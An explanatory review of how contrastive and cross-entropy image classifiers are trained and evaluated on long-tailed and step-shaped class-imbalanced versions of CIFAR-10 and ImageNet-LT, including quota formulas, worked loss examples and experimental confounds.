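# Long-tailed and step-shaped class imbalance as tests of image classifiers trained with contrastive objectives

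## Basic concepts of contrastive training and class imbalance

A training set is class-imbalanced when it contains many more examples of some classes than of others. Image classifiers trained on such sets usually recognise the common classes well and the rare ones poorly. To study this problem under controlled conditions, researchers take a benchmark with equally many images per class, delete images from some of the classes, train a network on the remainder and test it on balanced data. Contrastive training is a family of methods in which a network learns by comparing images with each other. The loss, which training minimises, falls when images that belong together get similar representations and other images get dissimilar ones. In these methods, the size of a class affects both how many of its images the network sees and which images they are compared with.

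CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, consists of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. If we keep all the training images of nine classes but only 50 of trucks, the imbalance ratio ρ, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest, is 100. Trucks are then a minority (or tail) class, and the other nine are majority (or head) classes. This is a step-shaped imbalance because there are only two class sizes; in a long-tailed set, the sizes fall gradually from class to class. Trucks now make up about a thousandth of the training images but still a tenth of the test images. A network that never predicts "truck" can therefore still reach 90% accuracy, so accuracy on the rare classes needs to be reported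 separately.

### Encoder, classifier and cross-entropy

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image x into a representation h(x), a vector of numbers (2,048 in ResNet-50, a widely used image network). The second part, usually a linear classifier, has a weight vector w and a bias b for each class. It computes each class's score, w·h(x) + b, and picks the class with the highest score.

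Ordinary training fits both parts at once with the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the network gives a truck image a truck probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training minimises the sum of the losses over all images. In the running example, automobiles contribute 5,000 terms to that sum and trucks contribute 50.

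### A shift in class frequencies

When a classifier is trained on imbalanced data and tested on balanced data, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the distribution of images within each class, p(x|y), does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They give the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and used in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia is more common in January, but infected lungs look the same in both months. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, but the probability of each class given the image does not.

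If the images to delete are chosen at random, label shift holds by construction. Its effect follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a certain kind of blurry photograph is three times as likely among trucks as among automobiles. Ignoring the other eight classes, the odds that such a photograph shows a truck are 3 to 1 on the balanced test set. In the training set, which has 50 trucks and 5,000 automobiles, the odds are 3 × 50 to 5,000, or 0.03 to 1, so the probability of a truck is about 3%. A network that has learned the training probabilities perfectly will therefore answer "automobile" for all such photographs and get three in four of them wrong on the test set.

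Logit adjustment corrects for class imbalance by subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its score. Here it raises the score for trucks relative to automobiles by log 100, about 4.6, and restores the odds of 3 to 1. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) derives this rule and shows that it requires scores that reflect the true training probabilities. No real network fully meets this condition, but its confidence must at least match its accuracy. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) found that retraining all the weights of a large pretrained network on long-tailed data drew representations within each class together in training, but test images of the rare classes stayed spread out. Label shift can therefore hold for the photographs but fail for their representations, and correcting by class frequency does not fix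 this.

### The self-supervised contrastive loss

Contrastive training works on the encoder directly and leaves the classifier for later. The version that much later work builds on is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It is self-supervised, meaning that it needs no labels. From a batch of N images SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies of each, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring, which gives 2N copies. Any one of them can serve as the anchor. The anchor's positive is the other copy of the same photograph, and its negatives are the remaining 2(N − 1) copies. For anchor i with positive j(i), the loss is

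$$\ell_i^{\text{self}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where z is the vector that the network computes for a copy, τ is a positive constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all copies except the anchor. This is cross-entropy again. The "classes" are now the other copies in the batch, and the right answer is the one that came from the same photograph.

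Every z has length one, so the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. When Chen and colleagues removed the unit-length constraint, the network got better at picking out the positive, but its representations got worse. A linear classifier trained on them reached about 57% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of a thousand classes, compared with 64.4% at the best setting with the constraint.

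The temperature τ determines how much the nearest negatives count. A negative at cosine similarity 0.9 weighs about 2.2 times as much in the denominator as one at 0.5 when τ = 0.5, and about 55 times as much when τ = 0.1. Chen and colleagues got their best result at 0.1 in their comparison of temperatures, while *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) ran SimCLR at 0.5, and theorists often set τ to 1 to simplify the algebra. Results obtained at different temperatures therefore apply to somewhat different losses.

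A projection head, a small network that researchers discard after training, maps the representation h to the vector z. Chen and colleagues found that a linear classifier did over 10% better on h than on z. They argued that the loss makes z insensitive to the alterations, so the head discards information that a later task might need. As evidence, they showed that a small network could identify which of four rotations an image had undergone 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z, where guessing gives 25%. *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection Head* (2024) reviewed the later literature and also concluded that the heads improve the encoder. This leaves a gap in the study of imbalance, because theorems about the contrastive loss concern z, while test accuracy is usually measured on h.

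### The supervised contrastive loss

Without labels, every other truck in the batch is a negative for a truck. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, changed that with a loss known as SupCon, in which all copies from the anchor's class are positives. Writing P(i) for the set of these positives and |P(i)| for their number,

$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

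The supervised contrastive (SupCon) loss averages the self-supervised expression over all the positives. Moving the sum over positives inside the logarithm lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. On the full, balanced CIFAR-10, Khosla and colleagues measured 93.6% for SimCLR, 95.0% for cross-entropy and 96.0% for SupCon, so the three methods have similar accuracy before images are removed to create class imbalance.

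The self-supervised loss and SupCon give different values for a batch of two trucks and one automobile, with two copies of each image. In this example, τ is 0.5 and the anchor is a copy of the first truck. Its dot product is 0.8 with the other copy of the same truck, 0.5 with both copies of the second truck, and 0 with both copies of the automobile. Dividing by τ gives 1.6, 1, 1, 0 and 0, whose exponentials are 4.95, 2.72, 2.72, 1 and 1, for a total of 12.39. The self-supervised loss is −log(4.95/12.39) = 0.92. SupCon also includes a term of −log(2.72/12.39) = 1.52 for each copy of the second truck, and the average of 0.92, 1.52 and 1.52 is 1.32.

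If the other truck moves closer, so that its dot products rise from 0.5 to 0.8, the denominator grows to 16.86. The self-supervised loss rises to 1.22 because a negative is now closer, while the SupCon loss falls to 1.22 because two positives are closer.

SupCon and the self-supervised loss can also coincide under imbalance. In the running example, about three in four truck anchors have no other truck in a random batch of 256 images. Their only positive is their own second copy, so for them SupCon is the same as the self-supervised loss. An automobile anchor in the same batch has 57 positives on average. Balanced contrastive learning (BCL), a later modification, averages within each class in the denominator so that large classes do not dominate it.

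### From encoder to classifier

A contrastively trained encoder does not predict class labels, so it needs a classifier. There are several ways to add one, and the resulting tests measure different things.

The most common evaluation is the linear probe, which freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on its representations. What the probe measures depends on its training images. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2022) trained the encoder on uneven data and the probe on the full balanced training set. In the running example, such a probe would see all 5,000 trucks, so if it still failed on trucks, the representation would be at fault. Training the probe on the uneven set reintroduces the shift in class frequencies, so low accuracy on trucks could come from either the encoder or the classifier. An intermediate option is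 to retrain the classifier with class-balanced sampling, which draws every class equally often from the uneven set. This removes the frequency bias, but the classifier still sees only 50 different trucks.

A nearest-centre classifier needs no training. It averages the representations of each class's training images to get the class centre, then assigns a test image to the class whose centre is closest. It has no weights that could grow with class size, but a centre computed from a handful of images may be badly placed.

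In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a network with ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed set of a thousand classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each (ρ = 256). Its accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images was 7.7%. When they froze the encoder and retrained only the classifier with class-balanced sampling, accuracy on these rare classes rose to 27.0%, while accuracy on classes with more than 100 images fell from 65.9% to 61.5%. Retraining the encoder along with the classifier gave a lower accuracy on the rare classes, 24.5%. Much of the original network's poor accuracy on rare classes therefore came from its last layer, where the weight vectors of common classes had grown longer than those of rare ones. The remaining gap between 27.0% and 61.5% is harder to attribute to either the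 encoder or the classifier, because the retrained classifier still had fewer than 20 images for each rare class. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that balanced retraining still recovers accuracy on rare classes even when the loss in the first stage already corrects for class frequency.

Fine-tuning also updates the encoder, often on a new set of images. When labels are plentiful, this training can outweigh the effect of pretraining. Chen and colleagues pretrained a wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet without labels, then tested it on a set of car photographs. A linear probe reached 60.0% and fine-tuning reached 92.1%, but a network trained from random weights reached 91.3%. Because pretraining made so little difference to the fine-tuned score, that score is weak evidence about the representation.

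The choice between a linear probe and fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two encoders trained on imbalanced data. Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, trained encoders on ImageNet-LT and tested them on eleven other image collections. Averaged over the eleven, cross-entropy scored higher than SimCLR with a linear probe (64.2% to 56.4%) but lower after fine-tuning (76.3% to 79.6%).

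Many recent papers on long-tailed data use a joint branch instead. The encoder feeds two heads, one with a contrastive loss and one with a cross-entropy loss that usually includes logit adjustment, and training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. When Jeong and colleagues used SimCLR's loss in this arrangement, its average accuracy with a linear probe rose from 56.4% to 68.5%, above cross-entropy alone. But the "SimCLR" encoder has then been trained with labels, so its accuracy on rare classes no longer measures the effect of the contrastive loss by itself.

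### The geometry of a trained network

A representation can be judged by its accuracy or by where the classes lie in it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks with cross-entropy on seven balanced datasets and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The representations of each class shrank towards a single point, the class centre. The centres moved to equal distances from their common mean and to equal angles from one another, as wide as possible. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the centres, and its decisions came to match those of a nearest-centre classifier. Papyan and colleagues called this pattern neural collapse. Later theory often uses the term for the shrinking alone, and here too it means that all training images of a class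 share nearly one representation. Test images may still be spread out. For example, 50 training images of trucks can share one point while the 1,000 test images of trucks scatter around it.

Papyan and colleagues found that the class centres form a regular simplex. With three classes, say automobiles, trucks and frogs, the centres are three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two arrows is −1/(C − 1), which gives an angle of about 96 degrees for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Every pair of classes is equally far apart, so no class has a built-in disadvantage.

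An orthogonal frame also has arrows of equal length, but every pair meets at a right angle. For three classes, the arrows are the edges that meet at the corner of a cube. This shape arises when the network's last step sets negative numbers to zero, since two vectors without negative entries can never be more than 90 degrees apart. Subtracting the average of the arrows from each one turns the orthogonal frame into a regular simplex, which for three classes is a flat star with 120-degree angles. Researchers can therefore give the same arrangement different names, depending on whether they centre the data before measuring.

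Class imbalance can disrupt the symmetric arrangement of classes. Jeong and colleagues trained on three ImageNet classes, first in equal numbers and then in the proportions 1000:10:1. SupCon and BCL both spaced the classes 120 degrees apart only when the data were balanced.

To explain such shapes, theorists mostly rely on the unconstrained features model, which several groups proposed independently. It drops the images and the encoder, treats each training image's final representation as a freely movable vector, and finds the positions that minimize the loss. The rationale is that a large enough network could put its representations almost anywhere. Without images, the model cannot distinguish a truck that looks like an automobile from one that looks like nothing else. It also has no test images, so it can show how the loss and the class sizes arrange the training points but not which errors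 a classifier would make on new data. Even so, Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* that for cross-entropy the model's solutions match the geometry of real trained networks on both balanced and imbalanced data.

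## How long-tailed and step-shaped training sets are built

To make an imbalanced training set, a researcher ranks the classes from the one that will keep the most images to the one that will keep the fewest. They then compute a quota for each class, keep only that many of its images, and leave the test set unchanged. Papers usually give a formula for the quotas, which determine the shape of the set. They tend to give less detail about the order of the classes and the choice of images, though both can change the results.

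### The quota formulas

Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2018) defined the step set in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*. It needs two parameters, the imbalance ratio ρ and the minority fraction μ, which is the share of classes that are small. If the balanced original has C classes of N images each, the quota of class c is

$$n_c = \begin{cases} N & \text{for the } (1-\mu)C \text{ majority classes} \\ N/\rho & \text{for the } \mu C \text{ minority classes} \end{cases}$$

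and the whole set holds NC(1 − μ + μ/ρ) images. The earlier example, in which only trucks are rare, is a step set with ρ = 100 and μ = 0.1. Buda and colleagues gave an example of why one parameter is not enough. Five classes of 5,000 and five of 500 (ρ = 10, μ = 0.5) make 27,500 images, and so do one class of 5,000 and nine of 2,500 (ρ = 2, μ = 0.9).

The same paper also defined a linear form, in which class size falls by the same number of images from each class to the next:

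$$n_c = N\left(1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right)\right), \quad c = 1, \dots, C$$

The long-tailed form that most later work uses comes from Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. Here class size falls by the same proportion each time:

$$n_c = N \rho^{-(c-1)/(C-1)}$$

For ten classes and ρ = 100, each class is 100^(−1/9), or about 60%, of the size of the one before. Cui and colleagues wrote the formula with this shrinkage factor, which they called μ, instead of ρ, so μ means different things in the two papers that later work builds on. They made training sets with ratios of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200. The formula has hardly changed since. *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2024) and *PI-H2T* (2025) both use it, although the first describes N as the size of the whole original training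 set. Taken literally, that definition would give the largest class 50,000 images.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) used both shapes in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, with the same ρ for each and μ set to 0.5. The table below applies the three formulas to CIFAR-10 at ρ = 100, with the classes in label order and fractions rounded down. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported the same ten long-tailed counts.

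| Class | Long-tailed | Step, μ = 0.5 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| automobile | 2,997 | 5,000 | 4,450 |
| bird | 1,796 | 5,000 | 3,900 |
| cat | 1,077 | 5,000 | 3,350 |
| deer | 645 | 5,000 | 2,800 |
| dog | 387 | 50 | 2,250 |
| frog | 232 | 50 | 1,700 |
| horse | 139 | 50 | 1,150 |
| ship | 83 | 50 | 600 |
| truck | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | 12,406 | 25,250 | 25,250 |
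| **Share of the largest class** | 40.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| **Share of the five smallest** | 7.2% | 1.0% | 22.8% |

All three sets have the same ρ, but ρ depends only on the sizes of the largest and smallest classes. The long-tailed set leaves out three quarters of CIFAR-10, and the step set leaves out half. Airplanes make up 40% of the long-tailed set, but its five smallest classes have 891 images between them, compared with 250 in the step set, so neither set is clearly more imbalanced. Cao and colleagues found the step set harder for a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy (36.7% error, against 29.6% for the long-tailed set), even though it has twice as many images.

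Some authors invert this ratio. Liu and colleagues, in their comparison of self-supervised and supervised training, divided the size of the smallest class by that of the largest, so their r = 0.01 is ρ = 100. Cao and colleagues divided the larger size by the smaller in their paper, but their published code takes an "imb_factor" of 0.01 for a set with ρ = 100. *Subclass-balancing contrastive learning for long-tailed recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on that code and keeps its convention. Kim, Jeong and Shin's code for *M2m*, a method that turns images of common classes into synthetic images of rare ones, takes 100 instead.

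### ImageNet-LT

ImageNet-LT, which Kang and colleagues used in the experiment on retraining classifiers, is the standard long-tailed set at larger scale. It comes from *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) and is a subset of ImageNet sampled so that class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a power law, with a power value of 6. A lower value would make the set more uneven. *To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019) lists 115,846 training images, 20,000 validation images and 50,000 test images.

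A Pareto-shaped training set has fewer large classes and more small ones than an exponential set with the same largest and smallest class sizes. ImageNet-LT, which follows the Pareto shape, has 1,000 classes ranging from 1,280 images down to 5. An exponential set with the same number of classes and the same range would hold about 230,000 images, twice as many as ImageNet-LT. The paper that introduced ImageNet-LT also introduced the usual way of reporting accuracy, in three groups: many-shot classes with over 100 training images, medium-shot classes with 20 to 100, and few-shot classes with under 20.

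Descriptions of ImageNet-LT vary between papers. *Balanced Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2022), the paper on the BCL loss, gives the power value as 0.6, and *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) gives the total as 12.21K images. These are probably errors in the text rather than differences in the data, since both papers give the same largest and smallest class sizes as the original. Hou and colleagues' code, for example, reads the images from fixed lists of file names, so a wrong number in a paper need not affect the training set.

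Each code base that uses long-tailed CIFAR-10 downloads the full CIFAR-10 dataset and builds the subset itself from the formula for class sizes, so two programs can produce identical class counts but keep different images.

### What each shape isolates

In a step set, all the rare classes have the same number of training images, so their average accuracy measures performance at a single class size. On CIFAR-10 with μ = 0.5, this average is computed over 5,000 test images. Cao and colleagues considered the clear division into two groups particularly useful for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to measure its effect.

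The step shape also makes the mathematics easier. In the unconstrained features model, swapping the names of two minority classes, or of two majority classes, leaves the loss unchanged. Ten class centres have 45 pairwise angles, but a theorist can therefore look for a solution with only three distinct values: the angle between two majority centres, between two minority centres, and between one of each. In the long-tailed set every class has a different size, so no such swap is possible and all 45 angles might differ. Kini and colleagues ran experiments on both shapes, and their step sets also had equal numbers of majority and minority classes.

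A step-shaped training set has only two class sizes, so a single training run cannot show whether accuracy falls steadily as a class shrinks or drops sharply below some threshold. Long-tailed CIFAR-10 covers ten sizes in one run, but each size belongs to a single class. A dip in accuracy at 387 images, the size of the dog class, may just mean that dogs are hard to recognise.

Researchers often group classes to smooth the curve, but the groupings vary. *Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (2023) counts the four largest classes of long-tailed CIFAR-10 as head, the next three as middle and the last three as tail. The code of Kim and colleagues puts three classes in the head, four in the middle and three in the tail. It also applies these groups to step sets, where they make little sense because, with the default settings, the middle group combines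 cats and deer (5,000 images each) with dogs and frogs (50 each).

Long tails are also used because they look more like real data. Cui and colleagues motivated them with collections in which a few classes contain most of the images, such as the species photographs of iNaturalist 2018, which has an imbalance ratio of 500. Buda and colleagues thought that step and linear imbalance represented most real cases. Both kinds of artificial training set resemble real data only in their class sizes, since randomly deleting truck images makes trucks rare without changing what kinds of trucks people photographed.

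### Total size and the number of rare images

Raising ρ in a long-tailed set removes a lot of data. *Improving Tail-Class Representation with Centroid Contrastive Learning* (2021) lists about 20,000 images for long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ρ = 10, 14,000 at ρ = 50 and 12,000 at ρ = 100. Liu and colleagues give exact counts of 20,431 at ρ = 10 and 12,406 at ρ = 100, a 39% reduction. A step set with μ = 0.5 shrinks by only 8% over the same range, from 27,500 to 25,250, because the majority classes hold nearly all the images and stay the same size. If accuracy falls as ρ rises in long-tailed sets, part of the drop may come from having less data.

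Liu and colleagues controlled for the total number of images by also training on balanced sets of the same size. The balanced counterpart of the 12,406-image set has about 1,240 images in every class. The difference in overall accuracy between models trained on the two sets is a fair measure of how much the uneven distribution lowers accuracy. Accuracy on trucks alone is harder to interpret, since the balanced set has about 25 times as many trucks.

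Buda and colleagues also held the total number of images fixed by comparing linear sets with step sets. At any given ρ, a linear set and a step set with μ = 0.5 contain the same number of images, as the table shows for ρ = 100. The network did worse on the step sets, so the total cannot fully explain the effect of imbalance.

The ratio also does not determine how many images the rarest class has. At ρ = 100, CIFAR-10 keeps 50 images of trucks, its rarest class, but CIFAR-100, which starts with 500 images per class, keeps 5 of its rarest. If a method works on one and fails on the other, the cause may be the number of images, the number of classes or both. To separate the ratio from the amount of data, Liu and colleagues shrank whole training sets to 75%, 50%, 25% and 12.5% of their size without changing ρ. At ρ = 100, the smallest CIFAR-10 set has about six truck images. They also built a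 harsher version of ImageNet-LT, with 80,218 images in total and 3 in the rarest class.

### Which objects become rare

The CIFAR-10 labels are in alphabetical order, so code that assigns quotas by label number always makes airplanes the most common class and trucks the rarest. The accuracy of each class then reflects both its size and how hard the object is to recognise.

Some classes are harder to classify than others even when all classes have the same number of images. In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images did best on ships and automobiles. It mistook 9% of cats for dogs and 9.8% of dogs for cats. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) found that cats were the most difficult class on average and attributed this to confusion with dogs.

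The effects of class size and class difficulty are hard to separate after an experiment has been run. *Beyond Static Costs* (2026) reports that on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ρ = 50, the classes with the most uncertain predictions during training also had the lowest test accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.94). The paper concludes that uncertainty captures intrinsic difficulty and not merely the number of images, and it gives airplanes and cars as examples of easy classes and dogs and horses as examples of hard ones. But in the usual label order, airplanes and cars are the two largest classes at that ratio, with 5,000 and about 3,200 images, while dogs have about 570 and horses about 240. If the experiment used that order, class size alone could have produced much of the correlation.

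Two studies can build step sets with the same ρ and μ but make different classes rare. On CIFAR-10, Buda and colleagues always took the minority classes from the start of the label order, so at μ = 0.5 the rare classes were airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. Cao and colleagues took them from the end, which made dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks rare. Kim and colleagues' code also takes them from the end by default. Buda and colleagues' choice also affects comparisons across μ. Raising μ from 0.2 to 0.5 added birds, cats and deer to a minority group of airplanes and automobiles, so the average difficulty of the rare classes probably changed along with their number.

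The class order also determines the ratio between classes that look alike. There are 2.8 cats for every dog in the long-tailed set at ρ = 100, and 100 cats for every dog in Cao and colleagues' step set. Since networks confuse these two classes even on balanced data, some of the extra error on the step set could come from this pair. Averaging results over several class orders would show whether it does.

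Buda and colleagues averaged over random choices of the minority classes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which networks train quickly. They drew 50 sets for each combination of ρ and μ, which made 4,050 different step sets. On CIFAR-10, where training took much longer, they tested fewer combinations and kept the minority classes fixed. For a step set with μ = 0.5, a control that needs fewer runs is to train a second time with the two halves swapped, so that every class is common once and rare once. For the long tail, ten rotated class orders would place every class once at every size.

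### Which images remain

When a class has a small quota, it matters which images are chosen. If two researchers each draw a long-tailed set at random with ρ = 100, they will have the same 5,000 airplanes and share about 60% of their automobiles, but on average they will share only 0.5 of their 50 trucks (50 × 50 / 5,000). Chance therefore has the most effect on the training images of the classes whose accuracy is of most interest.

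To see how much results varied, Buda and colleagues built three versions of a step-shaped ImageNet set, each with different minority classes and images. Each version had 100 classes of 1,000 images and 900 classes of 10. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well a network ranks images of one class above all others (100 is perfect and 50 is guessing). Ordinary training scored 90.7, 90.5 and 90.1. Undersampling, which cuts every class down to ten images, scored 88.4, 84.1 and 83.7. The random starting weights may account for part of this spread, but a single run would have given a misleading picture of undersampling.

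Repeating an experiment with new random seeds does not necessarily redraw the images. The code of Kim and colleagues keeps the first images of each class in the training file until the class's quota is full. A new seed can change the starting weights and the order of the batches, but the 50 truck images stay the same, so error bars from such repetitions leave out the variation between draws. Random deletion guarantees label shift, but keeping the first images produces it only if the file order is unrelated to what the images show.

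Keeping a subset fixed ensures that every method trains on the same images. Liu and colleagues fixed each of their sets for this reason, and the BCL paper reused an existing version of long-tailed CIFAR for a fair comparison. But a small advantage on one fixed subset might not hold on another.

Some self-supervised studies have drawn more than one long-tailed subset from the same dataset. *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (2022) used five long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100. *Temperature Schedules* also used several random splits, but it chose the length of training on the first and applied it to the others. The best design trains every method on each of several subsets, which makes the comparison fair and shows the variation between subsets.

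### Epochs, updates and batches

Researchers can fix the length of training in epochs, meaning passes through the training set, or in updates of the network's weights. The choice matters when training sets differ in size, because at a given batch size a smaller set provides fewer updates per epoch. Cui and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with batches of 128 images. That comes to about 78,000 updates on the full CIFAR-10, 40,000 on a step set at ρ = 100 and μ = 0.5, and 19,000 on the long-tailed set. The network trained on the long-tailed set gets about a quarter as many updates as the one trained on the full set, so some of its extra errors could be due to shorter training.

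Buda and colleagues instead gave every CIFAR-10 network 70,000 updates with batches of 256. Training therefore uses each image of the full dataset about 360 times, but each image of a step set at ρ = 50 and μ = 0.5 about 700 times, which gives the network more opportunity to memorise the few images in the rare classes. Liu and colleagues lengthened self-supervised training on their thinned sets to keep the number of updates equal, but they chose the number of epochs for supervised training on the thinned versions of ImageNet by cross-validation.

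Total size also affects contrastive training, because the loss for each image depends on the other images in its batch. For a truck in a random batch of 256 images, the chance that the batch contains at least one other truck is about 64% in the long-tailed set, 39% in the step set with μ = 0.5, and 24% in the earlier example, where only trucks are rare. All three sets have the same ρ and 50 trucks, but SupCon has fewer chances to pull two different trucks together when the rest of the set is larger. Kini and colleagues added a flipped copy of each image so that every image had a positive. This keeps the loss well defined, but it doesn't add pairs of different trucks.

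### Balanced test and validation images

Almost all studies leave the test set balanced. Buda and colleagues did so because scores on a common test set are easier to compare and because keeping all the test images gives the most precise estimate for each class. The precision still varies between benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, while ImageNet-LT has 50, as *Long-Tailed Recognition by Mutual Information Maximization between Latent Features and Ground-Truth Labels* (2023) notes. If a network recognises 30% of a class, the standard error from the test images alone is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images and 6.5 with 50. This is one reason to report ImageNet-LT results by groups of classes.

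Validation images, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate, are more of a problem. Buda and colleagues trained eight models for each method and CIFAR-10 set, over four learning rates, and kept the one that scored best on the test set, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. The code of Kim and colleagues sets aside 100 test images per class for validation and tests on the other 900. This keeps the validation and test images separate, but at ρ = 100 it leaves twice as many truck images for validation as for training. ImageNet-LT has 20 validation images per class, more than any of its few-shot classes has for training. Someone with a truly rare class would not have these extra images, or would train on them.

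## Controlled experiments with ordinary classifiers

Networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy are the baseline for judging contrastive training. Cui and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested it on the full balanced test sets. The table lists the network's error rates and the size of the rarest class.

| ρ | CIFAR-10, rarest class | CIFAR-10, error | CIFAR-100, rarest class | CIFAR-100, error |
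|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 6.6% | 500 | 29.1% |
| 10 | 500 | 13.6% | 50 | 44.3% |
| 20 | 250 | 17.8% | 25 | 48.9% |
| 50 | 100 | 25.2% | 10 | 56.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 29.6% | 5 | 61.7% |
| 200 | 25 | 34.3% | 2 | 65.2% |

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the imbalance ratio ρ from 10 upwards adds four to six percentage points to the error, partly because the training set also shrinks.

These averages also don't show how unevenly errors are distributed across classes. Cao and colleagues removed 90% of the negative reviews from a balanced training set of film reviews, so ρ was 10, and trained a network to tell positive from negative. Its mean error was 36.8%, but it misclassified 2.9% of the positive test reviews and 70.8% of the negative ones.

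### The grid of ratios and minority fractions

Buda and colleagues varied the imbalance ratio and the fraction of minority classes separately. On MNIST, they used nine ratios from 10 to 5,000 and every minority fraction from 0.1 to 0.9. Including training sets with linear imbalance and several remedies, they trained 22,500 networks. On CIFAR-10, they trained 640 networks, at ratios of 2, 10, 20 and 50 with two, five or eight minority classes. On ImageNet, where each network took five days to train, they trained 15.

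The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the classes. An AUC of 99% for trucks means that a random truck image gets a higher truck score than a random image from another class 99% of the time.

The AUC fell as the imbalance ratio ρ rose and as more classes became rare. On ImageNet it was 99.5 with balanced data and 99.4 with 100 rare classes at ρ = 10. It dropped to 96.3 with 800 rare classes at ρ = 50, and to between 90 and 91 with 900 rare classes at ρ = 100. The last training set had only about a tenth as many images as the balanced one, and Buda and colleagues warn that their training settings may have suited it poorly, so we can't attribute the whole nine-point fall to imbalance.

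Imbalance reduced performance more on harder tasks. It took roughly 100 times as much imbalance on MNIST as on CIFAR-10 to cause a similar drop. Even in the most extreme MNIST set with linear imbalance, where the rarest digit had a single training image, the AUC barely changed.

Three results suggest that the distribution of images across classes matters as well as the total. First, performance differed between step and linear sets of equal size. At ρ = 50 and μ = 0.5, the five smallest CIFAR-10 classes have a total of 500 images in the step set and about 5,900 in the linear set, which probably explains most of the difference. Second, oversampling, which repeats images from the smaller classes until all classes are equally large, raised the AUC in almost every MNIST and CIFAR-10 case without adding new images. Third, undersampling sometimes beat ordinary training even though it discards images.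 Still, oversampling never matched training on the full balanced set, since repeating an image does not replace the missing ones.

### Misplaced thresholds and lost discrimination

Low accuracy on trucks can have two causes. The network may give trucks higher truck scores than it gives other images, but still score them higher as automobiles, which is a threshold error. Or its scores may fail to separate trucks from automobiles, which is a loss of discrimination.

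The threshold error comes from the shift in class frequencies between training and test. With 50 trucks and 5,000 automobiles in the training set, the shift lowers the log-odds of "truck" against "automobile" by log 100, or about 4.6. The network therefore predicts "truck" over "automobile" only for photographs that are more than 100 times as common among trucks as among automobiles. On a balanced test set, a ratio above one should be enough.

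Buda and colleagues removed this shift by dividing the network's output for each class by the class's training frequency, which raised accuracy. The AUC stayed the same because the division multiplies every image's truck score by the same constant, which keeps the images in the same order. (With more than two classes, rescaling the results to add up to one could change the order slightly.) The gain in accuracy therefore came from correcting threshold error, whereas a low AUC indicates that the network has lost some of its ability to tell the classes apart.

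AUC can be high even when accuracy is low, though. Buda and colleagues' network for balanced ImageNet had an AUC of 99.5 but misclassified 62.6% of the test images. Most of the comparisons used to compute AUC are easy, such as a truck against a goldfish, so a network can score well while confusing trucks with the few classes that resemble them.

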